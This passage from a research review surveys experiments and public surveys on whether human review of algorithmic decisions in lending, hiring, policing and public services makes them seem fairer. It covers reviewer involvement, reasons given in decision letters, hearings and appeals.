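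The ratings for a human alone depended heavily on who the human was. A police officer deciding alone was rated no higher than software. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suspect that this reflects distrust of the police after events such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020, though they didn't test it. The school board was rated nearly as high alone as with help from software, perhaps because a board is a group.

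Participants also rated how accurate they expected each procedure to be. They expected high involvement to be the most accurate, and saw no clear difference between a human alone and software alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach estimated that these expectations explained a considerable part of the fairness advantage of high involvement over a human alone, but almost none of the penalty for software alone. Participants therefore seem to object to full automation for reasons other than expected mistakes. The method can't fully separate judgments of fairness from judgments of accuracy, because each person gave both ratings in a row, and someone who likes a procedure may score it well on everything.

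### An official who usually follows the software

Of the four procedures, low involvement comes closest to nominal oversight. Participants knew that the official usually relied on the software, yet they rated this procedure 4.84 for fairness, against 4.89 for a human alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach conclude that people accept a certain amount of delegation. The law is stricter, since under the ICO's draft guidance each decision the official didn't examine would count as solely automated.

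The near-tie between low human involvement and a human alone is weaker evidence for token review than it seems, because it averages differences in opposite directions. In policing, low involvement scored 0.23 points higher than a human alone, which could be chance. In school admissions, it scored 0.29 points lower, which probably isn't chance. Parents might well object to an admissions board that mostly defers to a computer if they compared it with one that makes its own decisions.

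Occasional review, the low-involvement condition, also scored only 0.20 points above software alone across the three settings. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach couldn't distinguish the gap from chance in policing or refugee placement taken separately. When they held accuracy ratings constant, low involvement scored below a human alone, though only at the edge of statistical significance. Participants may have rated the procedure higher because the software was accurate and lower because the official did so little.

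This official examines some cases and can overrule the software in any of them. An employee who clicks "confirm" on every file does less, and none of the four descriptions fits him. A bank is unlikely to describe him accurately in its letters, and if an applicant believes that he studied her file, the rating for high involvement applies. Going by these averages, a bank with an occasional reviewer would gain 0.36 points by describing him as thorough, compared with the 0.20 it gained by having him.

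### A reviewer for uncertain cases

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found no benefit from a reviewer. Their 267 participants read about Kim, who applies online for a loan and gets a refusal by email a few hours later. Yurrita and colleagues varied four things independently:

- Oversight. Either the process is fully automated, or a bank employee checks the decision when the software's confidence is low.
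- Explanation. Some participants saw only which information the bank had asked for. Others also saw how much each item had counted and what would have changed the result.
- Contestability. Kim has no appeal, or can object and add information, or can ask a new person to decide afresh on the original information.
- Stakes. The loan is for a house or a holiday.

Participants rated procedural fairness on seven items, including voice, consistency, freedom from bias and correctability. Yurrita and colleagues published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, which helps stop researchers from picking whichever result looks best.

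The researchers had expected oversight to raise procedural fairness, but the two groups' averages were almost identical. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by about 7 to 1. Oversight made no detectable difference whether the loan was for a house or a holiday, or whether or not there was an appeal.

The other changes to the procedure raised fairness ratings. Explanations strongly raised ratings of informational fairness, accounting for 22% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. The chance to appeal raised ratings of procedural fairness, where the equivalent figure was 14%. Both kinds of appeal had about the same effect. Procedural fairness predicted how fair participants found the process overall better than informational fairness did. If the bank could make only one improvement, these results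 favour offering an appeal over having an employee check uncertain files.

Even with an appeal, though, participants didn't think Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice in the process at −1.84 without an appeal and at −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on the type of appeal. In their comments, 47 people asked for some way to discuss or negotiate the result with a person.

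Yurrita and colleagues also analyzed the seven items separately. Oversight didn't improve ratings on any of them, and it slightly lowered ratings for consistency and freedom from bias. They hadn't planned these tests, and anyone who runs dozens of tests will find some differences by chance. The lower ratings do fit some participants' comments, though. Thirty-nine said that software helps to remove human bias, so in their view a reviewer could bring it back. Yet 75 wanted more human involvement than their version offered, including people whose version already had a reviewer. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that participants may divide decision-makers into human and not human. Because the software judged Kim first, they may have classed the whole process as not human.

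### When the decision is about the participant

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave 579 Mechanical Turk workers what looked like a decision about themselves, so the workers seemed to have something to lose, unlike most people reading about Kim. They read that the site was testing an algorithm to award its Masters qualification, which gives access to exclusive and often better-paid tasks. They submitted their worker ID and were told that they had passed or failed. The result was random, as the researchers explained at the end.

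Some workers read that the algorithm made the final decision, while others read that staff then considered its decision "on a case-by-case basis". Adding the staff review raised fairness ratings by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. Failing lowered workers' ratings by about 1.04 points, more than twice the 0.40-point drop caused by a table showing that the algorithm made far more errors for some groups than for others.

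Nagtegaal (2021) also studied people affected by decisions, asking public employees to judge how managers make decisions about them. According to Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's summary, employees rated a human as fairer than an algorithm for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, but preferred the algorithm for simple tasks. A combination of the two scored in between and wasn't statistically different from a human alone. Adding a person might therefore make a performance review seem fairer, but not the calculation of travel expenses.

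### Why the results differ

The experiments' results look less contradictory on a common scale. The table shows roughly how much higher each hybrid scored than software alone, calculated from the published figures.

| What the person does | Experiment | Advantage in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Always makes a separate analysis | Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | 0.36 |
| Sometimes makes a separate analysis | Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | 0.13 |
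| Considers each result "case by case" | Wang and colleagues | 0.06 |
| Checks cases where the software is unsure | Yurrita and colleagues | About 0 |

The last three could all be measurements of the same small benefit. Yurrita and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of about half a standard deviation, and used a strict significance threshold because they were testing 11 hypotheses. If the true advantage were 0.13 standard deviations, they would have had only about a 4% chance of detecting it, so their failure to find an effect is weak evidence against a small one.

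It is more informative about large effects. The margin of error around their estimate is about a quarter of a standard deviation either way, so an advantage of 0.36 is unlikely in their setting. An advantage that large is also unlikely in the setting Wang and colleagues studied, because their data are compatible with an advantage of only up to about 0.2. Small samples can't explain why neither experiment found a benefit close to that of high involvement, so something else must differ.

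The results might conflict because some participants judged as citizens and others as decision subjects. Wang's participants were decision subjects, and the reviewer made little difference to their judgments. But the reviewer also made no difference to Yurrita's participants, who were onlookers. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked people how much they would want each procedure used for the general public and for a case of their own, and the answers hardly differed. Imagining a case of one's own is a weak substitute for having one, but none of these results suggest that the participant's role explains the conflict.

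Whether participants knew the outcome fits the pattern better. They knew it in both experiments that found no benefit, but not in the one that found a clear benefit. Yurrita's participants knew about the refusal, yet explanations and appeals still strongly affected their ratings. So if this explains the pattern, knowing about a refusal would have to weaken the effect of the reviewer in particular, perhaps because people think a reviewer who let the refusal stand was no use to Kim.

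Wang's figures weakly suggest that the effect of staff review depends on whether the worker passed. Where the algorithm's error rates were similar across groups, staff review raised ratings from workers who passed by an estimated 0.22 points and lowered ratings from those who failed by an estimated 0.20. The difference between these estimates just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a larger experiment is needed to test it.

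The type of task seems to matter less for hybrids than for people deciding alone. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, high human involvement scored higher than software alone by 0.52 points in policing, 0.59 in school admissions and 0.58 in refugee placement. A human alone scored higher than software by anywhere from almost nothing to 0.45 points. However, all three tasks were public decisions that are hard to reduce to numbers. Many of Yurrita's participants thought the loan decision rested on sound facts, and people who see lending as a calculation may not see what a reviewer would add.

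The remaining possible explanation is what participants read about the reviewer's work, the only one that any of these experiments varied at random while holding everything else constant. Changing "always" to "sometimes" in the description of the official's own analysis lowered the rating of Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's hybrid by 0.36 points. Yurrita's employee reviews only uncertain cases, so no human reads an application that the software confidently refuses, and participants had little reason to give the bank credit for the employee's involvement.

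Wang's experiment fits this explanation less well, because staff who consider every case ought to count as highly involved. But the workers read only one sentence about these staff, among others about the algorithm's designers, transparency and error rates. They couldn't tell from it whether staff examine a worker's record or just glance at the result. By contrast, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants read that the official would "in each case conduct an in-depth analysis".

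The studies also asked different questions. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked directly how fair the procedure was. Yurrita's average includes items such as Kim's influence over the result, which an employee checking files in a back office can't improve. Including such items could hide a small benefit in the average, but it wouldn't explain why none of the seven items rose.

A detailed promise of independent analysis seems to make a procedure look fairer, while a vague or partial one has little effect. It is less clear whether a detailed promise would also make the procedure look fairer to someone who has just been refused. Researchers could test this by giving Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's descriptions to loan applicants and telling only half of them whether their loan was approved.

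### What a vignette can't show

Participants in vignette experiments decide quickly and have nothing at stake. Those in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study spent about eight minutes on three vignettes. The researchers acknowledge that hypothetical answers may differ from real reactions, but they cite work by Hainmueller and colleagues (2015) in which such experiments predicted real behaviour remarkably well. In that work people compared options, whereas Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants each saw a single procedure. So did Yurrita's, who might have valued the reviewer more if they had also read about a bank without one. Real applicants also usually see only one procedure, but voters debating whether to automate benefit claims can compare several.

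A vignette also describes the reviewer in only a few words. Nobody listens to the participant explain a divorce or treats her with respect, so these experiments can't measure what she might gain from contact with a person. They also leave out what happens over time. In Mok's experiment, the analyst and the model earned similar ratings until one of them made a mistake, so a vignette that describes a procedure without mistakes may miss a difference that appears in practice.

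The samples are narrow too. Men made up 63% of Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants, Yurrita's were English speakers from rich countries, and Chugunova and Luhan's averaged 25 years old. Opinions may also have changed since these experiments. Wang and colleagues recruited their workers in early 2019, and the most recent of the experiments appeared in 2023. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach call such results snapshots, because people's acceptance of algorithms can change quickly.

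Participants also accept the vignette's description as true, including the statement that an official analyses every case. A real bank's applicants have to rely on the bank's word, and the bank benefits from being believed. None of these experiments let participants believe in a careful review and then revealed that it was a formality. They therefore don't show how much of the benefit would survive a news story that the reviewer handled four hundred files a day, or whether trust would end up lower than if the bank had never mentioned a reviewer.

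A vignette also cannot show whether anyone received a better decision. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants expected high involvement to be the most accurate procedure, but they were given no error rates. They would therefore have given it the same rating of 5.20 even if the official had introduced more errors than he corrected.

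## Experiments on reviewers' qualifications, reasons and appeals

An applicant who reads that a bank employee reviewed her file will probably assume other things about him, such as that he knows about lending, would notice a mistake and could explain why she was refused. Some experiments measure these assumptions. Others add features of human review, such as specific reasons or a hearing, to software decisions and measure how much fairer human decisions still seem.

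### What people assume about the reviewer

In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied software that Amsterdam had proposed for finding homes illegally rented to tourists. They first interviewed 21 people who rented out property, then sorted the answers using a standard model of trustworthiness based on ability (competence at the task), benevolence (goodwill towards the person affected) and integrity (sticking to acceptable principles).

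Nineteen interviewees judged ability by whether a civil servant took part, and 13 judged benevolence that way. Twenty judged integrity by what the decision was based on, often because they wanted to know which rule they had broken. Nine looked at where the data came from. One asked whether a 35-square-metre flat and a neighbour's complaint proved anything.

Yurrita and colleagues then tested these ideas on 223 people. Each read one of eight versions of the procedure, which differed in three ways:

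- Profile. Either the AI flags a property and a civil servant decides whether to send a warning, or the warning goes out on the AI's output alone.
- Model type. The AI either checks fixed conditions or calculates a probability.
- Data source. The AI uses public records or footage from doorbell and street cameras.

Only the profile had a clear effect of its own. Participants rated the procedure with a civil servant higher on ability, benevolence and integrity, and the difference was largest for ability. Even with the civil servant, benevolence averaged −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −1.68 for the AI alone. Model type and data source had no detectable effect on integrity, despite what the interviewees had said.

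The next question was why the civil servant made the procedure seem fairer. Yurrita and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. For ability it goes like this:

1. Adding the civil servant raised fairness ratings by 1.25 points on a seven-point scale.
2. Adding the civil servant also raised perceived ability.
3. Participants who saw more ability gave higher fairness ratings.
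4. Multiplying the effect in step 2 by the relationship in step 3 gives the gain that runs through ability, which was 1.40 points. That accounts for the whole 1.25.

The same calculation for integrity gives 1.23 points. The two results overlap, since they can't both be separate parts of 1.25. When the researchers analysed all three qualities together, a one-point rise in ability went with 0.42 more points of fairness, and a one-point rise in integrity with 0.63. Benevolence made no detectable difference. So although participants thought the civil servant had more goodwill than the AI, perceived ability and integrity explained the effect on fairness.

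This explanation is less certain than the effect, because Yurrita and colleagues assigned the civil servant at random but couldn't assign people's beliefs about him. People who already found the procedure fair may have rated him as able for that reason. The mediation analyses and the results on how the profile affected perceived integrity were also exploratory.

The gain of 1.25 points is more than twice the largest average difference in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment. Earlier studies comparing hybrid with fully automated decisions, including Yurrita's 2023 loan experiment, had mostly found no difference. Yurrita and colleagues suspect that they found a difference this time because their civil servant makes every decision and the AI only advises, whereas the employee in the loan experiment checked only uncertain cases. The questionnaire may also have contributed, because participants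 answered 17 questions about the decision-maker before they rated fairness, which would have drawn their attention to whoever was deciding.

### Expertise and effort

If perceived ability matters, people should rate experts above amateurs. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed US Facebook users content moderation decisions and randomly attributed them to paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels or juries of users. Participants saw expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms or juries, so having human members wasn't enough to make juries seem as legitimate as experts. Legitimacy isn't quite the same as fairness, however.

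The evidence is less clear on whether a careful reviewer makes decisions seem fairer than a hasty one. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants on sentencing, bail and arbitration. According to a seminar summary, NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, some participants read about a judge who reviewed the case thoroughly and others about one who reviewed it briefly. Having a judge decide with an algorithm's recommendation closed the whole gap in perceived fairness between a human and an algorithm, even when the judge's scrutiny was minimal. The gap closed fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that people viewed hybrid decisions much like human ones.

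Hermstrüwer and Langenbach had found that an official who analysed only some cases lost most of the advantage of one who analysed them all. A possible reason for the difference is that a brief review is still a review of every case. People may also assume a judge is competent because of the office, but not assume the same of a bank employee. Either way, the newer result is worrying because it suggests the public may not notice a token reviewer. Chen and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the danger that nominal oversight will legitimise a badly flawed algorithm.

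### Reasons in the letter

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested whether giving reasons for a decision could partly substitute for a human decision-maker. They ran an online experiment with 4,250 people, representative of Germany's population by age, gender and education. Each participant read about an asylum seeker who wants to move near his sister, a mother who wants a bilingual daycare place, and a graduate applying for a master's course, and then saw the authority's decision letter for each case.

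Half the participants saw letters signed by an official, and half saw unsigned letters with a sentence stating that the decision was fully automated. Henning and Langenbach also varied the reasons. In the daycare case, the mother gets a refusal with one of these:

- no reasons;
- an empty statement that the authority follows the applicable regulations;
- the general rule, which concerns capacity, distance and the admission date;
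- a counterfactual reason, that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away;
- a causal reason, that the centres she chose have no places.

Participants rated the decision and the treatment of the applicant from 1 to 7, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings. The table compares each letter with a signed letter that gives no reasons, using their estimates across all three cases.

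| Reasons | Signed by an official | Automated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 | 0.58 |
| Empty statement | +0.40 | −0.28 | 0.68 |
| General rule | +0.34 | −0.10 | 0.44 |
| Counterfactual | +0.74 | +0.53 | 0.21 |
| Causal | +0.82 | +0.64 | 0.19 |

Specific reasons raised ratings for both kinds of decision, but more for automated ones, so the gap between them shrank by about two thirds. An automated letter with a causal reason was rated 0.64 points higher than a signed letter with no reasons. These figures suggest that if a bank currently sends signed refusals without reasons, automated letters with specific reasons could seem fairer. With specific reasons, the gap almost vanished for the master's course but remained at 0.26 to 0.36 points for daycare.

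Causal and counterfactual reasons did about equally well overall. But in the daycare case, participants preferred the causal reason, perhaps because telling a mother that she should have looked for daycare further away sounds like blaming her.

The empty statement raised ratings by 0.30 to 0.40 points, even though it told the applicant nothing about her case. For signed letters about the master's course, it raised them as much as specific reasons did. Participants couldn't check whether any reason was true. A bank could therefore get some of the benefit of giving reasons from an empty statement, and perhaps the rest from a plausible explanation that doesn't describe how the software reached its score.

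### A hearing before a person or an algorithm

A person might seem fairer because he can listen. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested this with a fictional man called John Smith, who wants a refund for a camera, bail or a lighter sentence, and never gets it. They varied three things independently:

- The decision-maker is a human or an algorithm. The descriptions presented both as highly competent.
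- John either gets a hearing or doesn't. If an algorithm decides, he speaks to a computer that transcribes his words and assesses his credibility and emotions.
- The reasoning is either a flowchart that anyone could follow or too complex to describe simply.

The first experiment had 1,710 American participants and used all three disputes. The second had 5,086 participants and used only the bail dispute. Their results on a seven-point scale were very similar.

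| Change to the procedure | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm replaces the human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The reasoning is easy to follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second experiment, participants rated an algorithm with a hearing and clear reasoning about the same as a human with neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". The comparison is reasonable where human decisions are opaque and made on paper, as many loan refusals are. But when both the human and the algorithm gave John a hearing and clear reasoning, participants still rated the human higher.

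Chen and colleagues found that people valued a hearing even before a machine, where the researchers had expected it might seem pointless. They found no reliable difference between its value before an algorithm and before a human, but their estimate allows for a human hearing being worth up to about a third of a point more.

They also asked participants about four things that might explain why the human was rated higher. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for an estimated 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. Whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and whether John felt he had a voice for 2%. The last figure is low because participants didn't think a human decision-maker gave John much more of a voice. It doesn't show that voice is unimportant, since a hearing clearly raised ratings.

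### Appeals

An appeal gives people both a second review and a chance to state their case. In Yurrita's 2023 loan experiment, an appeal raised perceived procedural fairness, but an extra reviewer did not. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) report a large online experiment in which social media users contested unfavourable moderation decisions through different forms of appeal. None of the designs improved perceived fairness, accountability, trustworthiness or feelings of control compared with having no appeal.

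The users' appeals suggest why. Many disputed the decision itself, but users also objected to the goal of moderation, to automation and to the inconsistency of the whole system, which an appeal about one post can't settle. Vaccaro's users also had to make the case themselves, whereas the loan experiment's participants only read that Kim could object, and an appeal may look better to someone who hasn't had to write one. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes later workshops on how to improve contestability, where users asked for representation, better communication and compassion in their own designs.

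People may also want an appeal even if it fixes few mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two hiring systems, eight times each. The systems varied at random in who decided, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected and which safeguards they offered. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that a job seeker chose a system.

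| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides among those who pass AI screening | 25.7 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| An option to ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent bias audit | 6.8 |

If job seekers valued re-review only for correcting mistakes, they should have valued it far more in systems that made more mistakes. In the simplest case, its value would triple as wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%. Given the average value of 15.6 points, it would rise from about 8 points to 23. The researchers could rule out an actual change of more than 3 points in either direction.

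The error rate strongly affected job seekers' choices. But they didn't know how often re-review succeeded, so some may have valued it as insurance without calculating how much it was likely to help. None of these systems had rejected them. The experiment measured which system people wanted, not how fair they found it.

Humans carried out all these re-reviews. The hiring study cites Lyons and colleagues (2022), who found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. A fast AI review that considers new evidence might therefore satisfy some applicants better than a six-week review in which an employee rereads the same file.

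### The human as such

People seem to find reviewed decisions fairer in large part because of the qualities they expect a human reviewer to have. Participants in the holiday-rental experiment credited the civil servant with ability and integrity. Those who read about John Smith thought a human would be more accurate and thorough. When Henning and Langenbach put specific reasons in the letter, most of the gap closed. This makes sense if people assume an official who signs a refusal had reasons but aren't sure a machine did.

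But these expectations don't explain everything. The four beliefs Chen and colleagues measured in 2022 leave nearly a third of the gap unexplained. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that expected accuracy explained almost none of the penalty for software alone. In Mok's loan experiment, participants rated a model below an analyst even though both made the same mistakes. The job seekers knew each system's rate of wrongful rejections and still strongly preferred one in which a human decided. They may have wanted someone who could consider their circumstances, or they may simply have objected to a machine making the final decision.

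If the benefit comes mainly from expecting reviewers to be competent, evidence that they miss errors should reduce it, which is a useful check. The benefit could also shrink as people come to think software is more accurate than humans. The part that comes from simply having a human involved would survive both changes, and a bank could get it without hiring anyone competent. The hiring experiment gave each system's overall error rate, not the share of the software's mistakes that a reviewer catches, so it can't show how job seekers would respond to learning that reviewers catch few of them.

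### When the result outweighs the procedure

Outcome favourability is the tendency to judge a procedure as fairer when it gives you what you want. In the 2020 experiment with Mechanical Turk workers, failing lowered fairness ratings by about 1.04 points, and staff review made almost no difference. In the later experiments, onlookers gave the ratings, and most of the safeguards raised them by between 0.3 and 0.8 points.

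The outcome of a decision can affect how people judge it even when they have nothing at stake. Pan and colleagues found that the perceived legitimacy of a moderation decision depended more on whether participants agreed with it than on who had made it. Someone who thinks a post is harmless may still object to its removal, even if an expert panel made the decision.

A change in a bank's approval rate can therefore hide the effect of a safeguard. Suppose a refusal lowers an applicant's rating by 1.04 points and a hearing raises everyone's by 0.29. If the bank introduced hearings while cutting its approval rate from 70% to 42%, the average rating wouldn't change, and a manager might conclude that hearings were useless. A change in the approval rate can also make a useless safeguard look effective. A reviewer who raised the rate by 10 percentage points would raise the average rating by about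 0.10, even if applicants didn't know about the reviewer and all the extra loans went to people who would default.

These figures come from different experiments, so the sums are rough. But they show why a bank shouldn't judge a reviewer by comparing satisfaction before and after hiring him. The bank would have to compare applicants who got the same result, or assign the review at random and account for any decisions the review changed.

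Researchers deal with the problem in several ways. In their 2022 study, Chen and colleagues had John lose every time. Yurrita and colleagues told the holiday-rental story in the third person to give participants less of a stake in the result. Such designs make it easier to isolate the procedure's effect, but they can't show how large that effect is compared with the effect of winning or losing.

Hearings and clear reasoning raised ratings even though John always lost, so a bad result doesn't always cancel the benefit of a good procedure. This makes it less likely that reviewers failed to help in some earlier experiments simply because participants knew about a refusal. But the participants who judged John's case lost nothing themselves. The Mechanical Turk workers believed they had failed, and Vaccaro's users had to contest a decision that went against them, so both groups were closer to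 the position of someone who has been refused. The safeguard didn't detectably improve perceived fairness in either experiment, though two experiments with different safeguards can't establish that losing makes people indifferent to procedure.

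## Surveys and interviews on what people want from human review

Most of the experiments described so far measure the value of a reviewer indirectly, through ratings by people who were not asked whether they wanted one. In surveys, large majorities say they want a human involved, and interviews give some idea of what people think that person would do.

### What job seekers expect a reviewer to do

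Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025), commissioned by the ICO, describes four online focus groups with 33 people who had applied for a job in the previous three months, plus interviews with three recruitment experts. One group consisted mainly of people who already disliked automated decisions. The study therefore can't show how common any view is, but it shows what people may have in mind when they ask for a human.

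At first, participants mostly imagined that either a person or a machine made the decision. They didn't consider the two working together until the researchers described it. The researchers then presented four levels of automation. Most participants accepted software that filters out applications lacking basic requirements. All participants reacted badly to full automation, and most didn't believe it happened in practice.

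They wanted a person in the process for several reasons:

- To notice exceptions. One participant imagined a strong candidate who ticks five of six boxes, and expected a recruiter to see the strength and a machine to see the missing tick.
- To make adjustments. Some worried that software would overlook what a disabled applicant needs, because such needs don't always fit in a tick box.
- To give feedback. Participants were tired of vague rejection emails and wanted comments on their own application.
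- To take the final decision. Almost everyone wanted this, along with regular spot-checks at different stages.

Participants said that people have common sense and can read subtext, but couldn't otherwise explain why a human would decide better. Some thought a human might decide worse. One described an interviewer whose "face drops" at a candidate's age or sex, and said that software would at least be consistent. Another thought that having people check an AI's results "would be a waste of time" when they could have looked at the applications in the first place.

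Being listened to matters more in some services than in others. Global Government Forum's *License to build*, which discusses research with the British public, reports fears of losing compassion and "the human touch", especially in health, social care and immigration. Sympathy may matter more to a benefit claimant explaining an illness than to a job seeker whose application is being screened.

### What representative surveys find

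The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a survey, run with the Alan Turing Institute, of 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. The sample came from a panel of people invited at random, and 62% of those approached took part, so it represents the public much better than volunteers from a paid-task website would.

In this survey, 63% of respondents weren't comfortable with AI systems making decisions that affect their lives. Respondents could then select everything that would make them more comfortable with AI. The most common choices were laws and regulation (72%) and procedures for appealing against AI decisions (65%).

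Another question described a trade-off: AI systems often aim to be faster and more accurate than a human can be, but nobody may be able to explain their decisions. In response, 37% said that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them, while only 8% put accuracy ahead of an explanation. Human decision-making was the most popular option among people aged 55 and over, but not among those under 35.

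The survey also listed possible concerns about particular uses of AI. The table shows how many respondents ticked each concern about software that assesses loans or welfare claims.

| Concern | Loans | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| It is less able than staff to consider individual circumstances | 59% | 60% |
| Staff will rely on it too heavily | 57% | 60% |
| Its decisions are hard to understand | 54% | 54% |
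| It is hard to know who is responsible for a mistake | 48% | 52% |
| It is less accurate than staff | 25% | 35% |
| It is more likely than staff to discriminate | 16% | 14% |

Among respondents, 44% expected loan software to discriminate less than bank staff, and 16% expected it to discriminate more. So if these respondents want a human reviewer, it is mainly to consider applicants' circumstances, explain decisions and answer for mistakes, and much less to protect applicants from discrimination by the software. More than half also expected staff to defer to the software, which would make human oversight nominal. But only 24% had heard of AI that assesses loans and 18% of AI that assesses welfare claims, so most were judging something they had just learned about.

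In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked more precisely how much human control people want. They surveyed representative samples of about 1,500 Swiss residents in early 2022 and again in mid-2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. For each of seven kinds of decision, including loans, job interviews and prisoner release, respondents chose the best way to make it. The table shows the average across all seven.

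| Best way to decide | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides alone | 8% | 7% |
| AI decides, and a human always checks and intervenes if necessary | 30% | 26% |
| A human decides with advice from AI | 42% | 41% |
| A human decides without AI | 18% | 26% |

In 2023, about 40% of respondents wanted humans to make hiring decisions without AI. Loans were a less sensitive case, and the average answer fell between the two middle options. The shift towards human control may have had causes other than ChatGPT, since the study had no comparison group without exposure to it.

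American surveys find similarly little support for leaving AI unsupervised. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten adults would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission or parole without human supervision. Yet 72% had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports a Johns Hopkins University survey of 2,122 adults in which more than 73% wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices. Even people with the most positive views of AI supported this right, so the demand may persist as people become more familiar with AI.

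In these surveys, very few people want AI to decide alone, but it is less clear how much they want a person to do. Most Swiss respondents chose one of the two arrangements that combine AI with a human, and a bank could cite that result in support of either one.

### When people have to choose

Wang and colleagues' study of job seekers was a choice experiment, in which people pick between options whose features vary at random. *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) used the same method with 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019.

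All participants compared systems for deciding on work visas, then systems for issuing parking permits. They were randomly assigned one of two versions of the parking task. Officials had little discretion in the version where they issued permits by location, and a lot of discretion in the version where they considered need and caring responsibilities. The algorithm made 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% of the decision, and an administrator always processed the application. The table shows how some of the changes affected people's choices, in percentage points.

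| Change to the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human share of the decision rises from 0% to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Algorithm's accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| An appeal becomes possible | +9 | +11 | +12 |
| Cost falls to £10, from £1,000 for visas or £100 for parking | +20 | +18 | +18 |
| Information about the algorithm becomes available | +3 | +5 | +3 |

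In the first row, only the result for visas is clearly different from zero. Even for visas, an appeal had more than twice the effect of a large human share. People who preferred dealing with officials to using an app chose visa systems with no human share 47% of the time and those with a 75% human share 54% of the time. Keen app users showed no such preference.

When officials had a lot of discretion over parking, participants seemed to like a human share of 25% best, though that result is statistically weak. The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, a summary for the public, suggests that people worry about human bias as well as about AI. Its headline overstates the effect on fairness. For visas, a 75% human share raised participants' fairness ratings by 0.02, compared with 0.06 for an appeal and 0.11 for better accuracy. For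 parking, Horvath and colleagues detected no effect of human involvement on fairness ratings. They also found little sign that a larger human share made people more tolerant of an inaccurate algorithm.

The job seekers valued human involvement about as much as a cut of 20 percentage points in wrongful rejections. Human involvement mattered far less in the visa task, where giving humans a large share of the decision had less than a quarter of the effect of a similar improvement in accuracy.

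The wording of the choices seems to explain the different results better than whether people were choosing a system to judge themselves or others. The job seekers chose between "AI decides alone" and a human who decides, which makes it clear who has the final say. It's harder to picture what an administrator does when an algorithm makes 75% of a decision. The job seekers would be judged by the system they chose, whereas the visa applicants were other people. But participants could imagine needing a parking permit themselves, and human involvement mattered no more to them in that case. The experiments also took place in different countries, more than six years apart.

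The job seekers didn't look closely at what the human would do, either. Wang and colleagues compared an arrangement where AI makes suggestions about applicants and a human decides with one where AI screens applicants first and the human decides only among those who pass, so nobody reads the rejected applications. Job seekers preferred the first by just three percentage points, and their preference was no stronger when the system wrongly rejected more people. An employer could therefore keep most of the appeal of human involvement even if the manager never sees the candidates the AI rejects.

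### Why the stated wish exceeds the measured effect

In the vignette experiments, adding a human reviewer to software usually raised fairness ratings by between zero and about a third of a standard deviation. That looks small next to a survey in which nine in ten people reject unsupervised AI, partly because a survey counts the people who want something, while an experiment measures how much difference it makes to them on average. Suppose 90% of applicants think a reviewer makes a loan refusal fairer, each by a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, and the rest see no difference. A survey would show 90% support, but the average difference in an experiment would be 0.09 points, which most studies are too small to detect.

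Survey respondents also see both options, "AI alone" and "AI with a human," whereas most participants in vignette studies read about only one procedure.

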